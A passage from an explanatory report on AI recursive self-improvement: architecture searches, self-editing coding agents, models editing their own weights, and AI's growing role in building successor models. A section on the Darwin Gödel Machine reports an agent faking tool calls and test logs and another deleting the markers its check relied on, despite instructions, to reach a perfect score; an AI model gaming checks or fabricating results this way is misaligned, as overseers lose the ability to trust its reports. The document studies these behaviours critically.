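| Gated DeltaNet (human) | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |

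The winning design's lead over DeltaNet shrinks from 1.52 points on the familiar tests to 0.25 on the new ones, as would be expected if it had been selected by luck. But Mamba2's lead also disappears on the new tests, and this search never selected Mamba2, so the new tests may simply be less sensitive to differences between such designs. Four of the five AI designs still beat DeltaNet on the new tests, and the average lead of all five is 0.29 points, so the gain is small but probably real.

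The headline comparison is also vulnerable to luck, because it compares the best of five AI designs with a single human one, Mamba2. Across all fourteen tests, the five AI designs score an average of 0.56 points higher than DeltaNet, while Mamba2 scores 0.34 points higher. The average AI gain is therefore less than twice the human gain, rather than "nearly three times" as large.

Liu, Nan and colleagues also reran the whole search twice with a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each rerun produced 120 results, and the best fitness scores differed by only about 3%. This makes it less likely that the original search was a fluke, but the fitness score includes the judge's rating, so a repeatable score doesn't guarantee that the search repeatedly finds better networks. The researchers also applied ideas from the search to three other families of linear attention. This check is more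 persuasive, because ideas that had helped DeltaNet only by luck would have no particular reason to help the others. All three improved at 340 million parameters: Mamba2 by 0.35 points, HGRN2 by 0.14, and an older design called GLA by 2.05.

### What ASI-Evolve added

The Russian article credits the 0.97 points to ASI-ARCH, while New Atlas credits them to ASI-Evolve, the later system from the same group. The figure comes from ASI-ARCH's search. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) present the same 1,773 rounds, five finalists and scores as the new framework's result in architecture design. The two papers give different amounts of training text for the 1.3-billion-parameter models, 15 billion tokens (pieces of words) in one and 100 billion in the other.

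New Atlas also wrote that ASI-Evolve was nearly three times faster at improving itself. That figure compares the sizes of two gains, not speeds, and the network that improved was DeltaNet, not ASI-Evolve.

ASI-Evolve's new results concern data and learning algorithms. In the data experiment, it wrote instructions for cleaning a large collection of academic web text, specifying what to delete and what to keep. Xu and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter models on the raw and cleaned versions. Cleaning raised the average score over 18 tests from 40.17 to 44.13, and the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 27.49 to 46.13. Some scores fell, including one for common-sense sentence completion. The average was 1.71 points higher than with DCLM, the best of the established human-made collections in the comparison, which is less than half the headline gain of 3.96 points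 over the raw text.

To search for better learning algorithms, ASI-Evolve started from GRPO, a method that has a language model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Over 300 rounds, it produced ten variants that beat GRPO on a small model. One of them compares each answer with every other answer in the group instead of with the average. On a model with 14 billion parameters, three variants beat GRPO in every area Xu and colleagues tested. The largest gains were on mathematics contests. On AIME 2024, for example, the score rose from 20.00 to 31.67, which is three or four more correct answers on an exam with only 30 questions.

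These results are more directly useful for building better AI systems than the attention designs, because any developer could use cleaner data or a better training algorithm without changing the network. But the system still depended on Xu and colleagues, who chose the three problems, the starting methods and the tests, and filled its library with research done by people. New Atlas quotes Xu Weixian, who led the work, as telling the Chinese outlet 36Kr that "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas are always proposed by humans".

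AI could take over some of that preparation. In a later ASI-ARCH experiment, GPT-5.5 chose the human-written papers for the library, and the search reached a slightly higher fitness score than when people chose them (2.55 against 2.52). Each version was run only once, so this suggests only that the AI's selection was no worse.

### A separate team and a newer model

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, worked on the same kind of problem using OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. Their search used a different starting design and method, so it does not replicate ASI-ARCH, but it tests whether agents can find better linear attention when designs are compared more strictly. Every design got the same amount of training computation, so one that used more computation on each piece of text was trained on less text. The team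 also rejected any design whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's.

The team consisted of 16 copies of the model, each given written guidance on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. Each copy kept private notes and could read all the agents' results. A scheduler gave more turns to agents whose ideas had worked, but reserved some for agents with little track record. In 80 turns, the team produced 63 designs that it could train and score.

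The best design was Context-First DeltaNet. It adds a second, simpler memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, the human design the agents started from, to hold context that is useful for every query. One agent had proposed correcting the main memory first and the simple one afterwards, which improved word prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval. Another agent saw that trade-off in the shared results and reversed the order, which produced Context-First DeltaNet. This looks more like research than random variation does, because the second agent used the results of a failed experiment to decide what to try next.

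The result also shows how much a search score can overstate a gain. The quick retrieval test that guided the search measured whether a model could find a fact planted in a long text. Accuracy on that test rose 21 points, from 28.91% to 50.00%. On the full version, where the model had to generate the answer itself, accuracy rose only 4 points, from 25.79% to 29.76%. Luck may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also measured somewhat different skills. When the researchers ran another search that rewarded only word prediction, the winning design did much better on one prediction test but worse on reasoning and retrieval.

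How the agents were organised also seemed to matter. Searches found weaker designs when the agents didn't have different backgrounds, didn't have private notes, or shared turns equally. Liu, An and colleagues conclude that these features help sustain discovery, but they ran each version of the search only once, so some of the differences could come from one run finding a good idea by chance.

### The designer stayed the same

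None of these searches changed the model that did the designing. ASI-ARCH's proposals came from o3 and GPT-4.1, and after 1,773 experiments both had the same architecture and weights as before. The agents accumulated notes that probably helped with later proposals, but the better layers went into small test networks, not into the models that designed them. Pepe (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, calls a similar set of results "a clear step toward recursive self-improvement". They are a step in that AI agents can do one of the necessary jobs. Recursive self-improvement would also require someone to train a new designer with the discovered architecture and find that it designs better networks than the old one.

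That designer would need to be far larger than the networks in these experiments, and gains in small networks don't reliably predict gains in large ones. On the eight tests that ASI-ARCH used throughout, the five finalists' average lead over DeltaNet fell from 1.77 points at 340 million parameters to 0.77 at 1.3 billion. Most of that fall comes from a single yes-or-no reading test, BoolQ, on which the smaller DeltaNet did unusually badly. Without BoolQ, the lead falls only from 0.95 to 0.78. As Context-First DeltaNet grew, its lead over its human-designed parent in retrieval shrank from about 4 points to 0.4, but in common-sense reasoning it went from slightly behind to nearly 2 points ahead. So some of the gains remain when the networks are four or nine times larger, but the largest networks tested had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

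## How do AI systems rewrite their own code and weights?

Some researchers have built agents that edit the program they run on, and a few have let a language model change its own weights. Architecture searches such as ASI-ARCH, by contrast, leave the designing system unchanged. The hard part of self-modification is deciding which changes to keep, because a system that accepts a bad change to itself may then be worse at making or judging the next one.

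### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with the strictest rule for accepting changes. It can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

The program starts with two parts. One interacts with the world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, generates possible rewrites and looks for a proof that one of them is worth making. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the rewards, and whatever its designers know about the environment. Utility is the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life:

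u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each moment, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the average over the ways the environment might respond. The machine rewrites itself as soon as it proves that:

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current program)

If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search for other rewrites. The proof therefore has to show that adopting the rewrite now is better than both keeping the program as it stands and waiting for a better rewrite. The proof searcher is also part of the code, so the machine could replace it with one that finds proofs faster.

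The machine could justify some rewrites this way fairly easily. If it found a sorting routine that always gives the same output in fewer steps, it could prove this from the description of its hardware. But a coding assistant couldn't prove that a new tool for searching a codebase would help, because that depends on how its language model uses the tool and on what projects people bring, and nobody can write down axioms that predict either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and add that a testing tool built for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

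Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to pass up some good rewrites because it could not prove their value. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. That is true if only a proof can justify a change, but engineers regularly adopt changes without one, by trying them and measuring the results.

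Later systems also test changes instead of proving that they help, so they lose the guarantee a proof would give. A test covers only the cases in it, not everything the machine might face later, so a change can pass and still do harm elsewhere. This risk is easier to tolerate in software, where trials are quick and engineers can delete a failed version. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) contrast software with robots, where each trial takes time and wears out parts, and restoring the old software does not repair a broken object.

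### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with coding tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, started it with a single simple coding agent. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. Each round then went as follows:

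1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a larger set.
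5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which involves writing solutions in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0%, and the starting agent 14.0%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

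The Polyglot figures come from only 50 tasks, which the search also used to pick the winner. On the full benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Gains from architecture searches shrink in the same way when researchers retest a winning design on fresh problems. More than two thirds of the gain remained, so luck explains only part of it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Polyglot search three times and got an average of 40.7% on the small set, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the first run was not unusually lucky.

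An experienced engineer could have written any of these changes, but the agents found and implemented them on their own. They learned to view part of a file and replace an exact piece of text, instead of handling the whole file each time. They also began to choose the best of several attempts and keep a record of what had already failed.

Results on other benchmarks suggest that the improved agent had not only adapted to its tests. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent.

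The results with other language models are just as uneven. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet inside the SWE-bench agent, the agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, gained only about one point when they gave it either Claude model. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary of the research, concludes that the improvements are general rather than tricks suited to one model, which the SWE-bench results support but the Polyglot results hardly do.

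### How much of the gain came from self-improvement?

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers ran versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
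| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most informative because its editor never improves. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so nearly two thirds of the full 30-point gain did not require a better editor. The other 11 points may come from better agents making better edits, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. With 200 tasks per agent, chance would typically produce a gap of about 5 points between two equally good agents, and the researchers did not report repeating the comparison.

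A second result supports the same conclusion. In the full version, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. An agent that produces broken agents less often is better at self-modification in a direct sense. But the figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its editor was free to change, so the editor's improvement depended on having good parent agents to choose from.

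The archive made the larger difference. Without it, all later edits built on any bad edit, and the search barely progressed. The archive let the search return to older agents or continue from an agent that had temporarily got worse. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score. A search that only edited the current best agent would have abandoned that line, and the version that worked this way finished about ten points lower.

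### The agent that gamed its check

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own behaviour. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out what looked like a tool call and its result without using the tool. In one case, it produced a log of six unit tests passing, though it had run none. Because the log remained in its input, the agent later treated the tests as passed.

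To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had their software add special markers to the record whenever the agent used a real tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent's score, up to a maximum of 2.0, depended first on avoiding such imitations and then on using real tools throughout.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2.0 through real improvements, such as removing faked tool results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the markers from the record, despite an instruction not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check could no longer detect imitations, but the agent could still fake tool use.

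The researchers call this "objective hacking". The edit replaced the markers with a tidier record format, so it isn't clear that the agent was trying to defeat the check. But a change that broke the check earned the top score whatever the reason. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that objective hacking was more frequent when the code wasn't hidden. They caught this case because the archive records every change and which agent made it, so they could read the edit that produced the sudden perfect score.

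### Choosing agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parent agents partly by their own test scores, but an agent that codes well is not necessarily good at improving coding agents. Suppose agent A solves 45% of tasks and its three children solve 38%, 40% and 41%. Agent B solves only 35%, but its children solve 44%, 47% and 50%. A looks like the better parent by its own score, but the children's scores suggest that modifying B is more likely to produce better agents.

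The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues at KAUST in Saudi Arabia introduced in 2025, is designed to favour agents like B. It scores an agent by the performance of its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys such agents, Wang's team proved that, under certain assumptions, having the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the true value can't be calculated, because it would depend on descendants that nobody has created yet, so the system estimates it from the descendants tested so far. Ren and colleagues therefore describe the method as an approximation to the Gödel machine.

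This comes closer than a coding score to measuring whether one change helps with the next. But a lineage can also do well because its founder passed on good code, even if its members are no better at editing. The swap test, which gives different editors the same program to improve, could distinguish better editing from good inherited code.

The developers report that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5-mini. This score is not directly comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0%, because the two systems used different language models and the Darwin figure comes from a subset of the tasks.

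SWE-bench Verified also has serious flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject some correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. These flaws make the scores less reliable as measures of coding ability. They affect the size of a gain less, since an agent and its descendants run on the same model and face the same tests. But a search can still produce agents that are better only at passing flawed tests, so the SWE-bench agent's improvement on Polyglot is better evidence of general skill than its improvement on SWE-bench.

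### Letting the agent edit the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edit their own code, but they can't change the procedure for choosing what to edit. The researchers wrote that procedure, which turns the test results and current code into an instruction for the agent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the original researchers, argues that this fixed procedure limits how far the system can improve.

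The fixed procedure works reasonably well in coding, because writing better code and editing an agent's code require similar skills. Other tasks lack this overlap. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't get better at rewriting its own program. Adding a separate system to improve the procedure doesn't help, because that system would also be fixed and would need another system to improve it.

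A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which chooses and makes changes. Both agents are ordinary code that the meta agent can edit, so it can change how it makes later edits. In the main experiments, the outer program still picks which versions to modify and runs the tests. The language model's weights do not change.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although the researchers hadn't designed them specifically for coding. The results outside coding were more striking. In paper review, where an agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.710. This gain is probably less dramatic than it looks. Random guesses between "accept" and "reject" should often be right, so a score of zero suggests that the starting agent gave no usable answers, and some of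 the gain may come from learning to answer in the right form.

The transfer experiment is better evidence that the improver itself improved. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for robots, and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. These hyperagents were better at producing good maths graders. When the researchers transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately, the meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. This experiment is close to the swap test because it tests whether an evolved improver does better on a problem it did not evolve on.

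The meta agents had added things that any long project would need, such as a memory that lasts from one round to the next and a record of how each version performed, so it makes sense that these would help in maths grading as well as in paper review. The gains might level off, though, because a system can add a missing memory only once, and later changes to it may help less. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments show useful improvements to the improver, but don't establish improvement that keeps accelerating.

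### Tests that get harder

All these searches can also stall when the test becomes too easy, because if every agent in the archive solves every task, the scores no longer distinguish good changes from bad ones. A University of Cambridge method called "Red Queen" makes the tests harder as the agents improve. The name recalls the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

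Harder tests keep the search informative, but they also make progress harder to measure. A score of 50% in a late round may reflect much more skill than 50% in an early one, or the new tests may just be different rather than harder. Researchers would still need a fixed held-out test to measure how much the agents had improved. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper had suggested a similar change as future work, letting the tasks evolve with the agents so that improvement no longer depends on one fixed goal.

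### Changing weights by training

The systems described so far leave the language model unchanged. Changing its weights is harder, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. Systems that change the weights usually let the model choose what to learn and use a training algorithm to adjust the numbers.

In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model reads a passage of text and writes its own study material, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. A standard algorithm then trains the model on that material. If the trained model gets better at answering questions about the passage without seeing it, the method rewards the model for writing material of that kind. SEAL therefore trains the model to write better training data for itself, which is part of the skill that further self-improvement requires. Fan, He and colleagues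 (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, point out that this material still changes the weights through gradient descent, the standard training method. The model influences what it learns, but people designed the procedure that turns the material into new weights.

A-Evolve-Training, which spent four cycles tuning a model with 30 billion parameters, takes over more of the training process. A system that can plan training experiments could save its developers a lot of work. But A-Evolve-Training changed another model's weights, not its own, and only a separate test could show whether the lessons it gathered made it a better trainer.

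### Editing weights directly

In November 2026, two groups reported that language models could edit weights without any training algorithm. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported first, in a 2 November blog post titled *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had GPT-6 Astra repair a small, far less capable reasoning model that tended to repeat itself endlessly. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights. This raised the small model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom.

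The small edit made a large difference because the problem was narrow. As a network processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the hidden state, a particular pattern across those numbers, and removed it from the output of two layers. The small model could presumably solve many of the problems already, and the edit let it finish. Astra could not improve another small model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. This suggests that the edit removed a fault and did not add mathematical ability.

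Astra worked on another model's weights, and Takehi's group named a model editing its own weights as future work. Fan and colleagues, led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, posted a preprint on 16 November that reports a model doing this. They used a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

In each session, the model received a copy of its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a workspace for running Python code. It could inspect and change the weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or examine its hidden states. The software blocked gradients and training algorithms, so every new value had to come from code the model wrote. The model then submitted its edit or withdrew it.

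One session shows how this worked. The model's starting report showed that it ran out of space on 80.5% of its answers, under a limit of 4,096 tokens, but that 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that its problem was stopping. It compared its hidden states on answers that finished with those on answers that didn't, found a direction that separated them, and tried to weaken that direction in a late layer. Its tests showed that this made things worse. After several more failures, it moved to layer 8, measured the direction again using 40 answers, and removed 5% of it:

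W → W − 0.05 uuᵀW

W is the table of weights that produces a layer's output, and u is the direction. The term uuᵀW gives the part of that output along u, so the formula reduces that part by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. Three tests favoured the edit, and the model submitted it. On 490 problems that no session had used, with a higher limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

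The larger gains came from a second set of sessions with an additional safeguard. Before the model decided whether to submit its edit, the researchers' software tested the edit once on practice problems that the model could not see. Fan and colleagues report the first eight of these sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five of them and submitted it in the other three. Those three edits raised accuracy on the same 490 problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, the last from 57.2% to 63.8%. The 0.5-point gain could easily be chance, but the two larger ones are very unlikely to be, even allowing for the choice of the best of three.

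The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer of the model. The setting affects how quickly the layer's memory fades. These layers use Gated DeltaNet, a human design that architecture searches have tried to improve on. The edited model ran out of tokens less often, and it solved one problem on which the original had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering.

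As in the MIT result, much of the gain seems to come from finishing answers rather than from reasoning better. Fan and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the model is still thinking at the token limit, so an edit that breaks loops raises the score even if the model is no better at mathematics. Developers might achieve some of this in other ways, such as with software that interrupts repeated sentences. But the edit adds no computation to each answer, and the model found it without being told the cause of the problem. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one GPU.

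### Repairing a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could find a fault they had introduced themselves. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one table of weights in layer 30 with very strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems, while the original solved 58.5%. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, told only that some of the copy's values were corrupted.

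The model first identified the earliest layers as the likely source of the damage, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output table with that table's typical weight. The largest was 1,397 times the typical weight in the damaged table and at most about 162 times in the others. The model capped extreme values in the damaged table and 19 others, which brought accuracy back to 33.0%. The changes to the 19 other tables lowered accuracy. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged table, accuracy rose to 55.0%, close to the original.

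The repair also worked on tasks that weren't used to find it. On six sets of image problems, the damaged copy averaged 7.3% and the repaired copy 70.2%, about 83% of the original model's accuracy. This is good evidence that the model removed the fault instead of adapting the copy to maths. But noise this strong is easy to spot by comparing the sizes of the weights, and a real fault might be spread over many weights that look normal. The model doing the repair was also undamaged, so the experiment doesn't show that a damaged model could repair itself.

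Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 failed at both tasks. The version with 2 billion parameters made no edits. The 4-billion and 9-billion versions added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion version did better mainly because it measured before it edited and dropped edits that failed. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. This is plausible, but each smaller version had only one session per task, all the versions belong to one model family, and the largest version also withdrew its edit in its first session. Outside groups have not yet repeated the result.

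### Why gains that start over do not compound

Fan and colleagues write that over the eight sessions the model in use "only gets better". That is true of the scores, but it is easy to misread. Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The 6.6-point gain therefore includes nothing from the earlier edits, and the accuracy after n sessions could at best be:

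original accuracy + the largest of g₁, g₂, …, gₙ

where g is the gain from each session, or zero if the model withdrew. If the edits had built on one another without interfering, it would have been:

original accuracy + g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

For the three submitted edits, that would be 68.3% instead of 63.8%. The real total would probably be lower, because every session targeted the same fault, and once one edit has stopped many of the loops, there are fewer left for the next to stop.

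Starting over is like asking eight people to correct the same draft separately and publishing the best version. Adding people will probably improve the best version, but each extra person helps less, and nobody benefits from the others' corrections. The steady rise is also weak evidence of learning, because three gains in random order would go from smallest to largest one time in six.

Even if the gains added up, the process would be recursive only if the edited model were better at editing, so that g itself grew. We can't tell from these sessions whether it is, because the original model made every edit. An edited model that finishes more of its answers might run better experiments on itself, or it might be no better at choosing what to change. Fan and colleagues suggest letting the edited model run the next session. The swap test could then show whether its edits were better than the original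 model's.

### How the systems compare

Luo and colleagues call a process recursive only if what a system keeps from earlier improvements makes its next revision better, and the improver then uses those gains to improve itself again. The table applies the three earlier tests to each system, and its last column is based on what researchers have measured rather than what the design allows.

| System | Did the system change itself? | Does the change last? | Does it help with the next change? |
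|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Yes, potentially all of its code | Yes | Yes in theory, but nobody has built one |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, its agent code | Yes, in the archive | Probably: scores were lower when the starting agent made every edit |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Yes, its agent code | Yes | The search favours it, but lineage scores also reflect inherited code |
| Hyperagents | Yes, including the code that makes the edits | Yes | Yes, in a limited test: evolved improvers also helped with maths grading |
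| Red Queen method | Yes, its agent code | Yes | Harder tests alone can't show this |
| SEAL | Yes, its weights, through a standard training algorithm | Yes | Partly: it learns to write more useful training data |
| A-Evolve-Training | No, it tuned another model | Yes, in the other model | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra editing a small model | No | Yes, in the small model | No, Astra stayed the same |
| Qwen3.5 editing its own weights | Yes, in a copy of itself | Yes, until another edit replaces it | Unknown: the original model made every edit |

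## How much of the work of building their successors do AI models do?

The Darwin Gödel Machine had one small program to improve. Building a commercial model is a far larger job, which companies divide among many kinds of specialist. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* mentions data scientists who work on the theory, coders who put it into practice, systems engineers who scale up small test models, other staff who find or generate training data, and safety teams who check the result. AI now does part of the work at most stages, but its share varies widely.

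| Stage | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | Suggests next steps | Set priorities and pick the problems |
| Designing experiments | Plans and runs experiments towards a goal with a clear score | Choose the question and the score, and judge open-ended results |
| Writing code | Writes most of it at Anthropic, and checks it for bugs | Decide what the code is for, and review it |
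| Training | Speeds up training programs and finds faults in training runs | Make the most important decisions about method, and negotiate for data |
| Evaluation | Analyses test results and grades other models' work | Decide which results to trust |
| Chips | Arranges circuits, and writes and checks their logic | Define what the chip does and how it works |

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that some observers see the trend as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Which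 view fits better depends on which tasks people have handed over to the models and how much checking they still have to do.

### Writing code

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other stage. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

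The figure is the share of lines of code that software attributes to Claude. It is probably an undercount, because the software misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code that ordinary programs generated. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code as well.

A second Anthropic figure also suggests that Claude's share is undercounted. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If a fifth of those lines were not Claude's, that fifth would be about 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged a day in 2024. Engineers probably weren't typing more code than they did before Claude could write it for them, and one employee said they had written none for about five months. Much of that fifth is more likely to be Claude's work that the software missed, or automatically generated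 code.

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code completes a task without the user correcting it, because counting lines of code doesn't show how hard the work was. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that this work would normally take two or three days.

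The 76% success rate depends on the judgment of a Claude model, which grades these sessions of other Claude models. The rise in the rate is more reliable than the rate itself, since a grader that consistently overrates sessions would inflate early and late scores alike. But the mix of tasks also changes as employees learn what Claude does well, and the grader could overrate newer models more if their mistakes are harder to spot.

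Faster coding has moved much of the effort to review. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and the company now uses a Claude reviewer to check every proposed change for bugs. When it ran this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. The reviewer is useful because expert engineers had missed those bugs, but it would have missed the other two thirds.

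People can't easily read everything that AI agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents' work in response. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. An agent's hour and a person's hour are not equal amounts of work, so the ratio is a better measure of how much there is to supervise than of who contributes most.

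### Making training faster

AI has also sped up the programs that train new models. The best-known early case is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It works like an architecture search, but it can work on any program whose results a computer can score. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to the code, and the most promising versions become examples for later proposals.

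One program that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve worked on was a kernel, a low-level routine that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. The tables don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the tables. Engineers had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring candidates by their measured running times. Novikov and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

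A 23% speedup in the kernel is consistent with a 1% cut in training time if the kernel took up about 5% of that time. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part took.

A 1% saving is still valuable on an expensive training run, and Gemini did help speed up the training of Gemini models. But for the process to compound, the cheaper training would have to produce a Gemini that made AlphaEvolve better at finding the next saving. A 1% saving would probably have too small an effect on AlphaEvolve's later searches to detect.

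Anthropic reports a much larger number for a similar task. It gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. The score comes from timing the code and running fixed checks, so no person or model has to judge the quality of the work.

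Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It doesn't mean that the company can train its commercial models 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain came from a routine that Google's experts had already tuned for real use, while code that starts out slow may leave room for a gain of several thousand percent. Comparing models' speed-ups is more informative, because the models all start from the same code.

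Anthropic says a skilled researcher would take four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. The figures show that Claude can now get much further than a person does in a working day, at least when someone has fixed the goal and the checks in advance. But Anthropic doesn't say how far the same researcher would get in a week, so we can't conclude that Claude is 13 times better than a person.

### The model that helped to create itself

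When OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself", it was describing help with later stages of the model's development. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) says that OpenAI staff used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Researchers used it to monitor the training run and to build programs that showed how its behaviour differed from that of earlier models. Engineers used it to find bugs in the agent code that surrounds it.

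In OpenAI's announcement, "itself" is accurate in the sense that an unfinished version of the model worked on the finished one, but "creating" suggests more than the listed tasks support. OpenAI didn't say that the model chose its own architecture, training data or goals, and an experienced engineering team could have done the same debugging. The company also didn't say how much time the model saved. The announcement is good evidence that a model can now do routine technical work in its own development, but not that the model would have turned out worse without this help.

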